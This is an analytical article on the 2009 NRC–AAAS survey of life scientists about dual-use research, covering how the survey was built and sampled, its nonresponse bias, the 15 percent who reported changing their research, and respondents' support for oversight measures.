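# The 2009 NRC–AAAS survey of life scientists on dual-use research

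## Why life scientists were surveyed, and who answered

In 2007 the National Research Council (NRC), the operating arm of the US National Academies, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) invited 10,000 life scientists to answer questions about research that terrorists could misuse. The NRC's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009) reports the best-known result, that 15 percent of respondents had changed their own research because they were concerned about such misuse. Only about a fifth of those invited responded, so the meaning of this and every other figure in the survey depends on who they were.

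### The dual-use problem

Dual-use research has a beneficial purpose, but others could misuse its knowledge, tools or techniques to cause harm. For example, the methods for weakening a live virus to make a vaccine can also have offensive applications.

US biologists had little practice in thinking about the security risks of their research. The United States gave up offensive biological weapons in 1969, and a generation later few of its biologists knew much about the old programme or the security agencies' concerns. Physicists, by contrast, had worked on government weapons research more or less continuously since the Second World War. Weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to US news organisations and politicians. Government officials indicated that the sender was most likely a microbiologist working in the United States. *Securing Life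 Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism*, an essay by the microbiologist Ronald Atlas in *Issues in Science and Technology*, described the result as a crisis for science that put the trustworthiness of scientists in doubt. Atlas later chaired the committee that wrote up the survey.

By April 2002 the National Academies had convened a committee on the problem under Gerald Fink of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its report, the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), became known as the Fink report. The committee thought it futile to lock up pathogens and biological know-how the way governments lock up fissile material, because the pathogens and know-how had already spread around the world. It proposed instead that particular experiments be reviewed, largely by scientists. It named seven types of risky study, including work that makes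 an infectious agent more lethal or a vaccine useless. These would need approval from Institutional Biosafety Committees, local bodies that already oversaw recombinant-DNA research at some 400 US institutions. Scientists and journals would keep control over publication. This approach is a form of self-governance, in which scientists, their societies, journals and institutions design and carry out oversight without the government imposing it by regulation.

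The Fink report also called for a national advisory board, and in March 2004 the Secretary of Health and Human Services chartered the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). According to Shea's briefing for the US Congress, *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* (2007), the board's duties included providing criteria for identifying dual-use research, guidelines for overseeing it and advice on a code of conduct. The board could have up to 25 voting members, none of them federal employees. It first met in the summer of 2005, and a few months later it unanimously advised that the benefits of publishing the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus outweighed the risk of misuse.

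The board adapted Fink's list into seven categories of experiments that might need special review, all involving microbes or toxins. In June 2007 it proposed an oversight framework for federally funded research, under which work in those categories would get an initial review. The government was still considering the proposal when the survey, which included questions about oversight, went out two months later.

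Binding rules already covered one kind of work, research with select agents. These are microorganisms and toxins whose possession, use and transfer the US government regulates because they could seriously harm public health or agriculture. Laboratories that hold them generally have to register, and the people who handle them need clearance. Unlike the seven categories, which are defined by what the experimenter is trying to do with an organism or toxin, the select-agent rules apply based on which one a laboratory holds.

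In September 2005 the NRC and the AAAS brought together more than 50 people to discuss how to educate researchers about dual-use issues. Participants repeatedly found that they lacked data on what researchers knew or believed. Almost nobody had asked working scientists for their views, and there was little evidence beyond anecdotes, so the two organisations decided to run a survey.

### Building the questionnaire

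NRC staff first collected as many questions as they could from members of the National Academy of Sciences, biosecurity experts, the staffs of the NSABB and the AAAS, and earlier surveys on similar topics. They gathered more than 60 and eventually cut them to 35.

The polling firm Greenberg Quinlan Rosner ran three focus groups in February 2007, two in Bethesda, Maryland, and one in San Francisco, each with eight to ten participants. The participants included university and company scientists, as well as people from the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the Department of Defense and a university biosecurity centre. Even among these participants, knowledge of dual-use research ranged from deep to superficial. The groups reached no consensus on how worried scientists were. Many participants, including some who thought misuse was a pressing concern, did not want to give up openness for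 security.

At a further meeting, practising scientists discussed how to get people to answer the survey. Everyone there expected a low response rate. They suggested announcing the survey before sending the invitation and showing respondents their progress through the questionnaire, and the organisers adopted both ideas.

In July 2007 the staff pretested the final draft on a few dozen biosecurity experts. This was probably a mistake, or at least a missed opportunity, because a pretest is supposed to catch questions that ordinary respondents will misread. The experts knew the vocabulary better than those respondents did, as the committee acknowledged in *Approach*, the National Research Council's chapter on method. They were unlikely to have trouble with the two questions that the committee later suspected respondents had misread, one about the seven categories (which came after a long technical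 preamble) and one about select agents.

The finished questionnaire, which appears in full in the National Academies' *Final Questionnaire*, opened with a welcome text that promised anonymity and estimated that the survey would take 20 minutes. The text described the subject as "potential security risks" from research and listed giving scientists a voice in policy as one aim. A short definition of dual-use research followed. The questions covered, in order, the respondent's own work; journals, scientific societies and possible controls; the likelihood of bioterrorism; and the respondent's background.

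The NRC appointed the committee named on the report only after the staff had settled the questionnaire, the design and the choice of whom to survey. The committee's members, one of them a survey statistician, oversaw the analysis and the writing. They may have been so frank about the data's defects because they had not designed the survey.

### From 64,787 members to 1,570 finished questionnaires

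The organisers wanted to learn about life scientists working in the United States, but no list of them exists. The National Science Foundation had counted 145,760 employed life scientists with doctorates in 2003, but this left out people whose highest degree was a master's and those with foreign doctorates. The organisers considered other societies, such as the American Society for Microbiology, and lists of federal grant holders, but chose the AAAS, which had more than 130,000 members, about 84 percent of them American. Of these, 64,787 had described themselves as life scientists.

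The survey ran on the web to save money and time, so invitations could go only to members with known e-mail addresses. That cut the sampling frame, the list from which invitees are drawn, to 24,194. The roughly 40,000 members without a known address may have differed from the rest in ways that mattered. The staff could check for differences only by scientific field, and found a close match. Medicine, for instance, accounted for 14.4 percent of all the life-science members and 14.1 percent of the frame.

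The staff took a systematic sample from the frame. They numbered the list, picked a random starting point between 1 and 24, and selected names at a fixed interval until they had 10,000. The interval should have been 2.4194 (24,194 divided by 10,000), but they used 2.4. Over 10,000 steps, the difference adds up to nearly 200 places, so even with the latest possible starting point, about 170 people at the end of the list, or 0.7 percent of the frame, had no chance of selection. This error matters little compared with the losses that came next.

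The survey ran from 8 August to 12 October 2007, with six reminders.

| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| AAAS members in the life sciences | 64,787 | |
| With a known e-mail address | 24,194 | 37% |
| Invited | 10,000 | 41% |
| Visited the survey site | 2,713 | 27% |
| Answered some or all of the questions | 1,954 | 72% |
| Finished the questionnaire | 1,570 | 80% |

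The response rate was about 16 percent counting only finished questionnaires and 20 percent including partial ones. This was good for a long AAAS web survey, where 5 to 10 percent was common, but somewhat low for web surveys in general. The committee cited a meta-analysis of 68 web surveys with a mean response rate of about 40 percent.

Most of the members who did not respond never reached the survey site. The committee guessed that some mistook the e-mail for a membership renewal notice, some found the subject dull, and others were tired of surveys. One focus-group participant had received more than a dozen survey requests in six months. Another 759 people reached the site but left without answering any questions.

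Some respondents also dropped out as the survey went on. According to *Additional Data and Analysis*, an appendix to the National Academies' report, 1,950 people answered the first question, 1,755 answered the questions about journals, 1,658 answered the main block on possible controls, and 1,588 answered the questions on the likelihood of an attack. Percentages from different parts of the survey therefore describe somewhat different groups.

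### Why silence can bias a survey

Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when people who do not answer a survey differ from those who do on what it measures. For a simple percentage, the error equals the share of people who did not answer multiplied by the gap between the two groups. If 80 percent do not answer, a gap of 10 percentage points puts the result off by 8 points. If there is no gap, there is no error, however few people answer. The committee was therefore correct that a low response rate does not by itself prove bias, but it does mean that nearly all of any gap becomes error in the result. The gap can also differ between questions, so a survey can be much less accurate on some questions than on others.

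The committee explained how a gap might arise using what the survey methodologist Robert Groves calls the "common cause" model, in which one thing influences both whether people answer and what they answer. For example, scientists who work with select agents might care more about regulation because it affects them directly, and so be more likely to respond. They might also be used to rules and more willing to accept new ones. If both were true, the survey would include too many of these scientists and overstate the support for regulation among scientists as a whole.

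The survey's data point the opposite way from the second half of the committee's hypothetical. Among respondents who had worked with select agents, 23 percent agreed that dual-use research needs greater federal oversight, compared with 27 percent of those who had not. If select-agent workers were overrepresented in the sample, they slightly lowered the measured support for federal oversight. Reducing their share of the answers from 28 percent to 10 percent raises the total by less than one percentage point. This is mildly reassuring for one question and one source of bias, but the correction does not account for anything else that made people in either group more or less likely to reply.

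The National Research Council committee could not estimate the size or direction of the nonresponse bias because it had no way to learn how nonrespondents differed from respondents. It considered three methods. It could not compare the two groups using membership records, because the AAAS had cut the link between names and answers to protect anonymity, and nobody could work out afterward who had replied. It could not compare the results with similar surveys of life scientists, because no broad ones existed. Telephoning or writing to a sample of nonrespondents would have cost money and also required knowing who they were. Promising anonymity was reasonable, since the questions touched on dangerous pathogens and on fears about colleagues.

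### Signs that the respondents were unusual

Two results suggested a problem. The more striking was that 458 of the 1,798 people who answered the question about select agents (25 percent) said they were working with them or had in the past.

In *Results of the Survey*, the third chapter of the National Academies' report, the committee compared this with official figures. At the end of 2007 the FBI had cleared some 15,000 people to work in registered facilities, and about 12,000 were working with select agents. That is equal to about 8 percent of the number of life scientists with doctorates, 145,760. The true share must be lower, because the clearances also cover technicians and non-scientific staff, and the 145,760 leaves out many life scientists. The committee concluded that fewer than 10 percent of working US life scientists could legally be working with select agents.

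It had several innocent explanations for the difference:

- The question covered a whole career, including work before 2002, when registration became compulsory. The organisers had worded it this way on purpose, because they feared that people would refuse to reveal current work.
- The questionnaire did not list the agents, so some respondents may not have known what counted.
- Clinical laboratories that diagnose an infection need not register if they destroy the cultures, or pass them to a registered laboratory, within seven days.
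- Small amounts of toxin are exempt as well. Many neurobiologists, perhaps most, have used tetrodotoxin or botulinum toxin to study nerve cells.

These are good explanations. The comparison set everyone who had ever worked with the agents against those cleared to do so at one moment, and neuroscientists made up about 9 percent of respondents. The remaining explanation, that people who worked with select agents were keener to answer, is the worrying one. If 10 percent of the 10,000 people invited had worked with select agents, then 458 of those 1,000 answered the question, a rate of 46 percent, compared with 15 percent for everyone else. A threefold difference seems too large to come from interest alone, so I think the best explanation is a mixture of keener responses and the other factors, in proportions that nobody can now determine.

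The respondents' fields give some support to the idea that interest played a part. Microbiologists, whose work the seven categories mainly concern, made up 6 percent of the people invited but 10 percent of the respondents who gave a field. For medicine, the share was 14 percent of those invited and 10 percent of those respondents. The figures for people invited come from the AAAS's records and the others from respondents' own answers, so small differences mean nothing, but these are among the largest in the list. Even so, four extra percentage points of microbiologists could add at most about four points to the share who had worked with select agents, which leaves most of the anomaly unexplained.

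The other warning sign was the high share of academics. They made up 71 percent of the respondents who named an employer, while AAAS records put 54.2 percent of the sampling frame at universities and colleges. The committee found this interesting but could not explain it. Different categories may account for part of the gap. The AAAS sorted another 22.5 percent of the frame into health care, non-profit organisations and "other". The questionnaire offered only industry, educational institution, government and other, and just 5 percent of respondents ended up in "other". A physician at a university hospital might count as health care in the AAAS's records but tick "educational institution" in the survey. The shares for industry and government barely differ between the two sources, which fits this explanation. It also fits with hospital and non-profit scientists not responding, and the drop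 in medicine hints that some of them didn't.

Because of these limitations, the committee reported the raw answers and declined to project them onto the AAAS's membership or US life scientists as a whole. It wrote that the survey "should be viewed as generating hypotheses rather than providing conclusive results." Atlas repeated the caution when presenting the findings in February 2009, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *NAS-AAAS Dual-Use Research Survey Results Released*. The committee departed from this caution in the report's summary, where it drew on the survey and its own analysis to assert that a basis of support for self-governance exists within the US scientific community, a population the survey could not describe.

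## How many respondents had changed their own research

Respondents answered the question about behaviour near the start of the questionnaire, before they had said whether anyone could misuse their work. The question, as printed by the National Academies, was whether they had "made any changes in how you conduct or manage research" out of concern that knowledge, tools or techniques from it "might be deliberately misused to facilitate bioterrorism." They then marked each of nine possible changes yes or no. A yes to any of the nine counts as a reported change.

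The web form skipped the question for people who had never done research, and some others left it blank. According to the response counts in the National Academies' appendix, 1,744 people answered it. Of these, 260 (15 percent) reported at least one change to their own research.

| Reported change | People | Share of 1,744 |
|---|---|---|
| Limited conversations about their research | 156 | 9% |
| Decided against collaborating with particular people | 72 | 4% |
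| Decided against a specific project or experiment | 69 | 4% |
| Decided against seeking funding for a project | 58 | 3% |
| Moved out of a research area altogether | 49 | 3% |
| Modified a conference presentation | 40 | 2% |
| Modified a manuscript | 38 | 2% |
| Decided against presenting at a conference | 31 | 2% |
| Decided against submitting a manuscript | 24 | 1% |

Five of the nine are forms of self-censorship, in which a scientist withholds or alters what they tell others about their research. The other four concern which research to do and with whom.

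Most of this restraint came before the publication stage. The 260 people reported 537 changes, and only 62 concerned a manuscript, so at least 198 people had changed their behaviour without altering or withholding a paper. Journal editors would have seen little even of the 62, because an unsubmitted paper leaves no record at a journal and an author who cuts material before submitting need not mention it.

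The most common change, limiting conversations, is also the vaguest. It could mean refusing to discuss a dangerous result with strangers or just being a bit more careful at conferences. At least 42 people reported only this change, because only 114 respondents reported more than one. Depending on how the answers overlapped, between 114 and 218 people (7 to 12.5 percent) made a change other than limiting conversations. Five people reported all nine changes. They may have been exceptionally cautious, or they may have clicked "yes" all the way down the column, and they make up about a fifth of the 24 who decided against submitting a manuscript.

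The question also didn't specify a time period. The median respondent had received their highest degree 24 years earlier, and someone who dropped an experiment in the 1980s would have answered yes. The 15 percent therefore covers whole careers and can't show how many scientists changed their research after the anthrax letters of 2001 or the Fink report.

### Who made the changes

Of the 1,376 respondents who were doing research and classified their own work, 215 (16 percent) thought it had dual-use potential. The share was 31 percent among government scientists, 26 percent in industry and 13 percent in universities. Only 82 said their work included any of the seven categories of experiments. The committee gives this as 5 percent, although 82 of 1,376 is closer to 6 percent.

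Of the 82 respondents whose work fell into the seven categories, 30 percent did not call it dual-use. The committee suggested that some of the work may have met the criteria but turned out to be harmless, since the categories are a screen for work that might be dual-use, or that these scientists may have disagreed with the list. They may also have misread the question.

The mismatch was larger in the other direction, since nearly three-quarters of those who called their work dual-use placed it outside the seven categories. Some of them were probably right. The National Academies' results chapter mentions a published analysis of a hypothetical botulinum attack on the US milk supply, which fits none of the categories because the analysis didn't involve modifying a microbe or toxin.

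Both classifications predicted behaviour, as did experience with select agents:

| Respondents | Number | Reported a change |
|---|---|---|
| Current work dual-use | 213 | 38% |
| Current work not dual-use | 1,153 | 11% |
| Current work in the seven categories | 82 | 34% |
| Current work not in the seven categories | 1,284 | 14% |
| Had worked with select agents | 453 | 24% |
| Had not worked with select agents | 1,119 | 11% |

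Scientists in industry (19 percent) and government (21 percent) also reported changes more often than academics (12 percent). Much of this gap is to be expected, since a larger share of the work in industry and government is dual-use.

About 81 of the 213 respondents who considered their current work dual-use had made a change (38 percent), as had about 127 of the 1,153 who did not (11 percent). So among those who had made a change and classified their current work, roughly 60 percent said it was not dual-use. About 28 of them placed their work in the seven categories, and about 180 placed it outside. Another 52 or so who had made a change had left research or skipped the classification. If these answers are accurate, most of the restraint came from scientists whose current work the NSABB's proposed framework would not have singled out for review.

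Timing probably helps explain why 127 respondents had changed their research over fears of misuse yet said it could not be misused. The behaviour question covered the past and the classification only the present, so a scientist who had abandoned a worrying line of work could truthfully answer yes to the first and no to the second. But only 49 people had left an area altogether, so this cannot explain all 127 cases. Others may have dropped the one experiment that worried them and kept the rest of their programme. Some may have been wary of the dual-use label because the questionnaire opened by mentioning plans for greater scrutiny. And limiting conversations takes so little effort that a scientist might do it over a risk too remote to count as dual-use.

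### What nonresponse does to the 15 percent

The committee's counts are enough to work out how much nonresponse bias could matter, although the calculations that follow are not the committee's.

If the 1,744 people were a random sample, and everyone in it had answered, the margin of error would be about 1.7 percentage points either way. That would put the true figure between roughly 13 and 17 percent, which sounds precise. The real uncertainty is far larger. The National Research Council recorded 284 invitations sent to e-mail addresses that did not work, leaving 9,716 people who could have responded. Subtracting the 1,744 leaves 7,972 people whose behaviour is unknown. The rate among all 9,716 depends almost entirely on what one assumes about them:

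| Assumption about the other 7,972 | Rate among all 9,716 |
|---|---|
| None had made a change | 2.7% |
| They had made changes at half the respondents' rate | 9% |
| They had made changes at the respondents' rate | 15% |
| All had made a change | 85% |

It is very unlikely that every scientist who had ever held back over misuse answered this one e-mail, and even less likely that everyone who ignored it had held back. The half-rate case is only an illustration, but the high share of select-agent workers among respondents makes it plausible. If that share were 10 percent instead of 29 percent, and the same proportion of each group had changed their research, the overall rate would fall from 15 to about 12 percent.

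The bias could also run in the opposite direction, because people who avoid talking about their research may also avoid questionnaires about it. The true rate still seems more likely to be below 15 percent than above it, but nobody can estimate how far below.

### What the committee had expected

Most of the committee's members were surprised that the number was so high. The little evidence they had pointed to something much rarer.

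At a biosecurity forum in Budapest in March 2008, 59 attendees, most of them life scientists, guessed by a show of hands how many US life scientists had taken action to protect dual-use research of concern. Forty-three guessed fewer than 10, 15 guessed about 100, one guessed more than 250, and nobody guessed more than 1,000.

Nonresponse could make 15 percent a badly wrong estimate for a wider population, but it matters much less for this comparison, which depends on the number of people who reported a change, 260. If they answered truthfully, that number alone exceeds the guesses that 58 of the 59 attendees made for the whole country. The comparison is a little unfair, since the actions described in Budapest apparently did not include limiting conversations. Leaving those out still gives at least 114 people, from a survey that reached only a small fraction of American life scientists, so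 the attendees had still underestimated how common such caution was.

The committee also had figures from the American Society for Microbiology, whose 11 journals had been screening manuscripts for dual-use content. Authors had modified four of more than 16,000 manuscripts. Two more were not published because their authors would not give full details of their methods, which the society regarded as essential to science.

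People often cited the society's figures as evidence that dual-use concerns hardly affected science. The committee noted that the share of survey respondents who had modified a manuscript, 2 percent, was substantially higher. But the society counted manuscripts, while the survey counted people, each of whom may have written dozens of papers. Suppose, for illustration, that respondents had written an average of 20 papers and that each of the 38 who reported modifying a manuscript had modified one. The survey's rate would then be about 0.1 percent of manuscripts, roughly four times the society's 0.025 percent, whereas the raw percentages differ by a factor of more than 80. Changes made before submission could easily explain a fourfold difference.

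Other journals and funders also identified few dual-use concerns. Rappert (2014) reports in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* that the Nature Publishing Group identified dual-use potential in only 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, and rejected none for that reason. The Wellcome Trust, a large British research funder, flagged two applications between 2009 and early 2014, and turned both down on scientific grounds. Rappert looks for the explanation mainly in how reviewers identify and weigh risks. The survey suggests an additional explanation, that some scientists screen out their own work before any reviewer sees it. Fifty-eight respondents had decided not to seek funding for a project. The committee knew of at least one similar case at the National Institutes of Health, where investigators withdrew a proposal after reviewers raised dual-use concerns.

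A 2006 study by Fischer for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, found far more change than the survey did. All 28 scientists Fischer heard from had dropped at least one select-agent project because of the new select-agent rules, and all had ended or altered at least one international collaboration. Fischer also collected reports of scientists destroying their pathogen collections before registration began. The committee contrasted these findings with its own survey, in which 24 percent of select-agent workers reported a change.

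The two results are compatible, though, because Fischer asked about reactions to regulation, while the NRC and the AAAS asked about fear of misuse. A researcher who stopped working on anthrax because of the paperwork would fit among Fischer's 28 respondents but should have answered no in the 2007 survey. Fischer's study is also weak evidence of how common such decisions were, because the sample was small and people may have replied because they had a grievance.

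### Responsible restraint or overreaction

In *Survey samples life scientists' views on 'dual use' research and bioterrorism*, the report's press release of 5 February 2009, the committee's chair, Atlas, said the result might mean that life scientists were responding responsibly to reduce the risk of misuse. But Atlas said some might also be "overreacting to the perceived threat", for example by breaking off collaborations and keeping foreigners out of their laboratories.

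The worry about foreigners came from optional comments at the end of the questionnaire. One respondent wrote that the largest threat was giving foreign students and researchers access to American academic laboratories. Another thought that training nationals of some countries in dual-use technology was against the national interest. The committee found these comments disturbing and speculated that such attitudes might explain some of the avoided collaborations. It had only a few such comments among several hundred, and it did not show that the people who wrote them were among the 72 who had avoided a collaborator.

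The answers can't show which reading is correct, because the question covered what respondents did but little of the information needed to judge it. A scientist who turned away a visitor with a troubling interest in aerosols would have ticked the same box as one who turned away a competent postdoc because of nationality. So would a scientist who was obeying the law, since the select-agent rules bar nationals of countries designated as sponsors of terrorism from access to the agents. Similarly, dropping an experiment is responsible if it was dangerous and had little scientific value, but a loss if it would have led to a vaccine. To tell these cases apart, the survey would have needed questions about what the research was, what the respondent feared, and what became of the work.

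The official summaries also slightly overstated the answers. The National Research Council's *Conclusions and Recommendations*, the report's closing chapter, says that some respondents "had broken collaborations", and the press release repeats this. The questionnaire offered only "decided against collaborating", which covers partnerships that never began. The same chapter identifies a larger gap and calls for research into whether the changes were helping national security or harming science.

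*Education and Outreach in the Life Sciences* (Burkbank, Wijesinha Rose and colleagues, 2008) reports a smaller survey that did ask about causes. It asked staff at the US Department of Energy's national laboratories whether they had made any of the same nine changes in the past two years. Eleven of 47 respondents (23 percent) reported at least one. Eight had limited their conversations, five had modified a presentation, four had modified a manuscript, and two had dropped an experiment.

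The 11 said that training, new guidelines and their own reading had contributed, and one respondent each mentioned client confidentiality and operational security. Those last two answers matter for the larger survey because they show that people will report a change made "because of concerns" about bioterrorism even when an employer's secrecy rules also played a part. Still, 47 people are too few to establish a rate. More than half of them had attended the department's training on dual-use research, and half considered their own work dual-use, so they were much more security-minded than the AAAS's members.

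### Research abandoned after 2002

Later evidence on abandoned or redirected research mostly concerns select agents, where the law changed in 2002 and researchers could compare publications before and after. Morse (2015) reviews this work in *Pathogen Security* and questions how much harm the original rules did. Morse co-chaired the government committee that designed those rules in the 1990s, which may have influenced this assessment.

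The most detailed study, by Dias and colleagues, counted papers on anthrax and Ebola, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules didn't cover, as a control. The number of papers rose markedly, though it should have fallen if many scientists had left these fields without being replaced. New authors also entered research on the live pathogens. Many of them did not stay, though Morse suggests that some were graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola.

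What fell was output per dollar:

| Papers per million dollars of funding | Before 2002 | After 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (control) | 26 | 17 |

Papers per dollar fell by about a third for the control, so something other than the select-agent rules was also making research more expensive. The steeper declines for anthrax and Ebola are consistent with costly regulation, but Morse points out that Dias and colleagues did not adjust for the type of research, the price of laboratory animals or the cost of working in high-containment laboratories. A large increase in biodefence funding could also have reduced the number of papers per dollar even if no one had abandoned any research.

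Some scientists left select-agent work, and more than one prominent researcher announced publicly that they would give it up rather than meet the legal requirements. In surveys by Sandia National Laboratories in 2004 and 2005, over 20 percent of select-agent researchers said the rules were affecting their collaborations, and about 40 percent had spent research money on security upgrades.

This count of papers is better evidence of how regulation and funding changed a field than the 2007 survey is, but it is a poor measure of the behaviour the survey asked about. It cannot show experiments that scientists decided not to run, and many scientists can leave a growing field without the count falling. It would also miss the most commonly reported change, since scientists who talk less about their work can go on publishing as before.

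## What respondents knew and which controls they supported

Near the end of the questionnaire, respondents estimated the size of the danger that had led some scientists to hold back their research. Earlier, they said which policies they knew of and what they thought of 18 possible measures against misuse. The committee used the answers to argue that scientists would support governing themselves.

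### The 28 percent and the 10 percent

The questionnaire asked about the chance of an act of bioterrorism in the next five years. According to the National Academies, the 1,587 people who answered gave an average chance of 51 percent for an act somewhere in the world, 35 percent for one in the United States, and 28 percent for one helped by knowledge, tools or techniques from dual-use research.

Answers to each of the three questions ranged from 0 to 100 percent. For the third, the most common estimates of the chance were 5, 10 and 50 percent, in that order, and the median was 10 percent. Since the mean was 28 percent, the higher half of the estimates must have averaged between 46 and 56 percent.

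The typical respondent saw a one-in-ten chance of an attack helped by dual-use research. The report's conclusions give only the mean, which overstates the typical estimate at more than one in four. Some of the many answers of 50 percent may not be forecasts, since people sometimes give that number when they have no idea.

The questions also did not specify how severe an attack had to be. In 1984 a religious group contaminated salad bars in Oregon with *Salmonella* and made about 750 people ill. A similar attack would count as bioterrorism, as would an engineered epidemic, so even the 10 percent figure does not estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

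Respondents' own work made almost no difference to their answers. The averages for people who did dual-use research, worked in the seven categories or had handled select agents were all within three points of 28 percent. The committee had thought that people close to the research might worry less, because they expected terrorists to use cruder methods, or more, because they knew how easy an attack would be.

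### Policies that few had heard of

Some leading journals had begun reviewing manuscripts for dual-use content in 2003, but more than two-thirds of respondents said they did not know whether journals in their own field had such policies. Only 16 percent thought that some or all of those journals told reviewers to look for dual-use potential, and 12 percent thought that some or all required authors to disclose it. About 1 percent had contacted an editor because a manuscript they were reviewing seemed to threaten national security, while 63 percent had reviewed manuscripts but never done so.

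Respondents knew just as little about codes of conduct. Of 1,743 people, 66 percent did not know whether any society they belonged to had a code covering dual-use research. Another 16 percent said yes, and when asked which society, they most often named the American Society for Microbiology (101 mentions). Its code condemned biological weapons but didn't mention dual-use research. The AAAS came second, with 85 mentions, although it had no code of conduct for its members and had formally decided against a broad one in the late 1980s. Perhaps some of those who named it guessed that an organisation running a survey about dual-use research must have a code on it.

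The committee found that no scientific society had a code specifically addressing dual-use research. On a strict reading, everyone who answered yes was therefore mistaken, and about 18 percent correctly answered no.

A later survey suggests that few journals had dual-use policies for scientists to know about. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp 2012) reports that the bioethicist David Resnik and colleagues approached a random sample of 400 life-science journals, of which 155 replied. Of these, 12 (7.7 percent) had a written dual-use policy, and 5.8 percent had reviewed a dual-use manuscript in the previous five years. One editor had handled such manuscripts without having heard the term "dual use". Another seems to have thought that a dual-use policy meant two kinds of peer review.

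Resnik's survey shares the 2007 survey's weakness, with a response rate of 39 percent, and journals with a policy may have been more likely to reply. It also counted all journals equally, although those with policies included *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which far more scientists read. Still, a biologist who published only in specialist journals could know nothing about dual-use policies without missing much. Policies remained rare for years, and in 2021 *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* still described journals with written policies as a minority.

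Resnik and colleagues called for more journals to adopt policies for reviewing dual-use research. Rappert objected that they had assumed such reviews were useful without looking at what the reviews had achieved.

### Eighteen measures

The National Research Council listed the share of respondents who supported each measure:

| Measure | Support |
|---|---|
| Principal investigators make the initial evaluation of their own research | 87% |
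| Principal investigators train their staff and students | 86% |
| Scientific societies have codes of conduct | 82% |
| University students receive lectures and materials | 68% |
| Scientists formally assure their institution that they are assessing their work | 67% |
| Funders require applicants to attest that they have considered dual-use implications | 60% |
| Journals have policies on publishing dual-use research | 57% |
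| Institutions provide mandatory training | 55% |
| Greater restrictions on access to specific agents | 47% |
| Certification of researchers who do dual-use work | 42% |
| Institutions review dual-use grant proposals before submission | 41% |
| Scientists take an oath | 38% |
| Classification of findings | 28% |
| Greater federal oversight | 26% |
| Altering or removing methods or findings before publication | 22% |
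| Licensing of common laboratory equipment | 21% |
| Restrictions on personal communication about research | 21% |
| Restrictions on publication | 21% |

The figures for codes and journal policies count "yes" answers, and the others combine "agree" and "strongly agree" on a five-point scale. Low support can reflect neutrality as well as opposition. On federal oversight, 46 percent disagreed and 27 percent were neutral.

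### Did respondents want self-governance?

The committee concluded that most respondents favoured self-governance, of the kind the Fink report had proposed, over additional mandatory regulation. The results at the top and bottom of the table fit this conclusion well, but those in the middle do not.

A majority of respondents supported mandatory training, and a majority also supported requiring grant applicants to attest that they had thought about misuse. Because the federal government funds most life-science research, the grant requirement would in practice often be a federal rule. Well under half supported an oath, which a profession can adopt without government involvement. The committee listed oaths among the "mandatory oversight actions" that respondents opposed, although the question did not say who would require one.

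It also listed licensing scientists as something respondents opposed, but they never answered a question about licensing. The question they answered was about certifying researchers who do dual-use work, and their average rating was close to the midpoint of the scale, which indicates indifference more than opposition.

Review of experiments by local committees was central to the Fink report's version of self-governance, yet only about 40 percent of respondents thought institutions should review dual-use grant proposals, and about the same share disagreed. The committee suggested that respondents may have disliked the review boards they already dealt with, or been unsure how the process would work. The question also covered all proposals with dual-use potential, while the Fink report proposed review for just seven types of experiment. Even so, respondents who supported self-governance mostly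 meant governance by the individual scientist.

Respondents who wanted more federal oversight also tended to be more supportive of the other measures. The committee measured this with rank correlations, which run from -1 to 1 and are positive when people who agree more with one statement also tend to agree more with another. Support for federal oversight had a correlation of 0.30 with formal assurances to institutions, 0.35 with an oath, 0.36 with mandatory training, and 0.38 with both institutional review and attestation to funders. This suggests that respondents did not see self-governance as an alternative to government control, and that they differed more over how much oversight they wanted than over who should provide it.

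Part of this may be an artefact, because some people tend to agree with any survey statement, and that alone produces positive correlations. This tendency probably doesn't explain all of it, since support for federal oversight was almost unrelated to the view that investigators should evaluate their own research (0.03) or train their staff (0.09). But nearly everyone agreed with those two statements, which left little variation to correlate with anything.

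The statement was that dual-use research needs "greater" federal oversight, so a scientist who was content with the select-agent rules and wanted nothing further would have disagreed. The 26 percent figure therefore measures support for more regulation in 2007 and is weak evidence of how many scientists accepted existing regulation.

### Materials, information and permission

A different reading is that respondents were willing to control dangerous materials but not information. The committee noted that restricting access to agents had far more support (47 percent) than any control on scientific knowledge (21 to 28 percent). Support for information controls was low even though many respondents thought published science could be misused. Forty percent said journal articles contained enough information for someone with college-level training to deliberately create a harmful agent, about twice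 the share who would restrict publication. Those who held this view were only slightly more likely to support restrictions on journals (a correlation of 0.16).

Laboratory equipment was an exception to this pattern. It is also a material, but only 21 percent of respondents supported licensing it, no more than supported restricting publication. Licensing equipment had less support than limits on particular pathogens, even though more respondents attributed the small number of attacks to terrorists' lack of equipment (51 percent) than to their lack of access to agents (36 percent). The likely reason is that licensing would have burdened more researchers. The proposed licences covered equipment "commonly used" in life-science research and would have reached nearly every laboratory, while limits on particular pathogens would have affected far fewer.

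Dividing the measures by who has the final say fits the answers better than the committee's division does. Under the eight measures with majority support, scientists would learn about misuse, consider it, or declare that they had considered it, or societies and journals would write a policy. Nearly all the measures without a majority would let someone else check, restrict or forbid what a scientist does. The one clear exception is the oath, which forbids nothing but had only 38 percent support. Dividing the measures this way accounts for the majority for mandatory training and the lack of one for institutional review, and the committee's division explains neither. But this division was made after looking at the answers, so it needs testing on new data.

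### Self-interest and competence

Scientists' preference for keeping the final say may not be a good reason to let them keep it. Smith and Kamradt-Scott (2014), in *Antipodal Biosecurity?*, argue that scientists prefer self-regulation "like most special interest groups", and that their interests can diverge from the public's. They would still leave publication largely to self-regulation, because scientists share results in so many forms during a project that restricting them is impractical. But they want independent review as a condition of federal funding. This review takes place before there are any results to restrict, and it need not be a large burden. Of more than 50,000 projects funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), fewer than 800 involved the agents that US policy then covered, and the NIH designated only 10 outside projects as dual-use research of concern.

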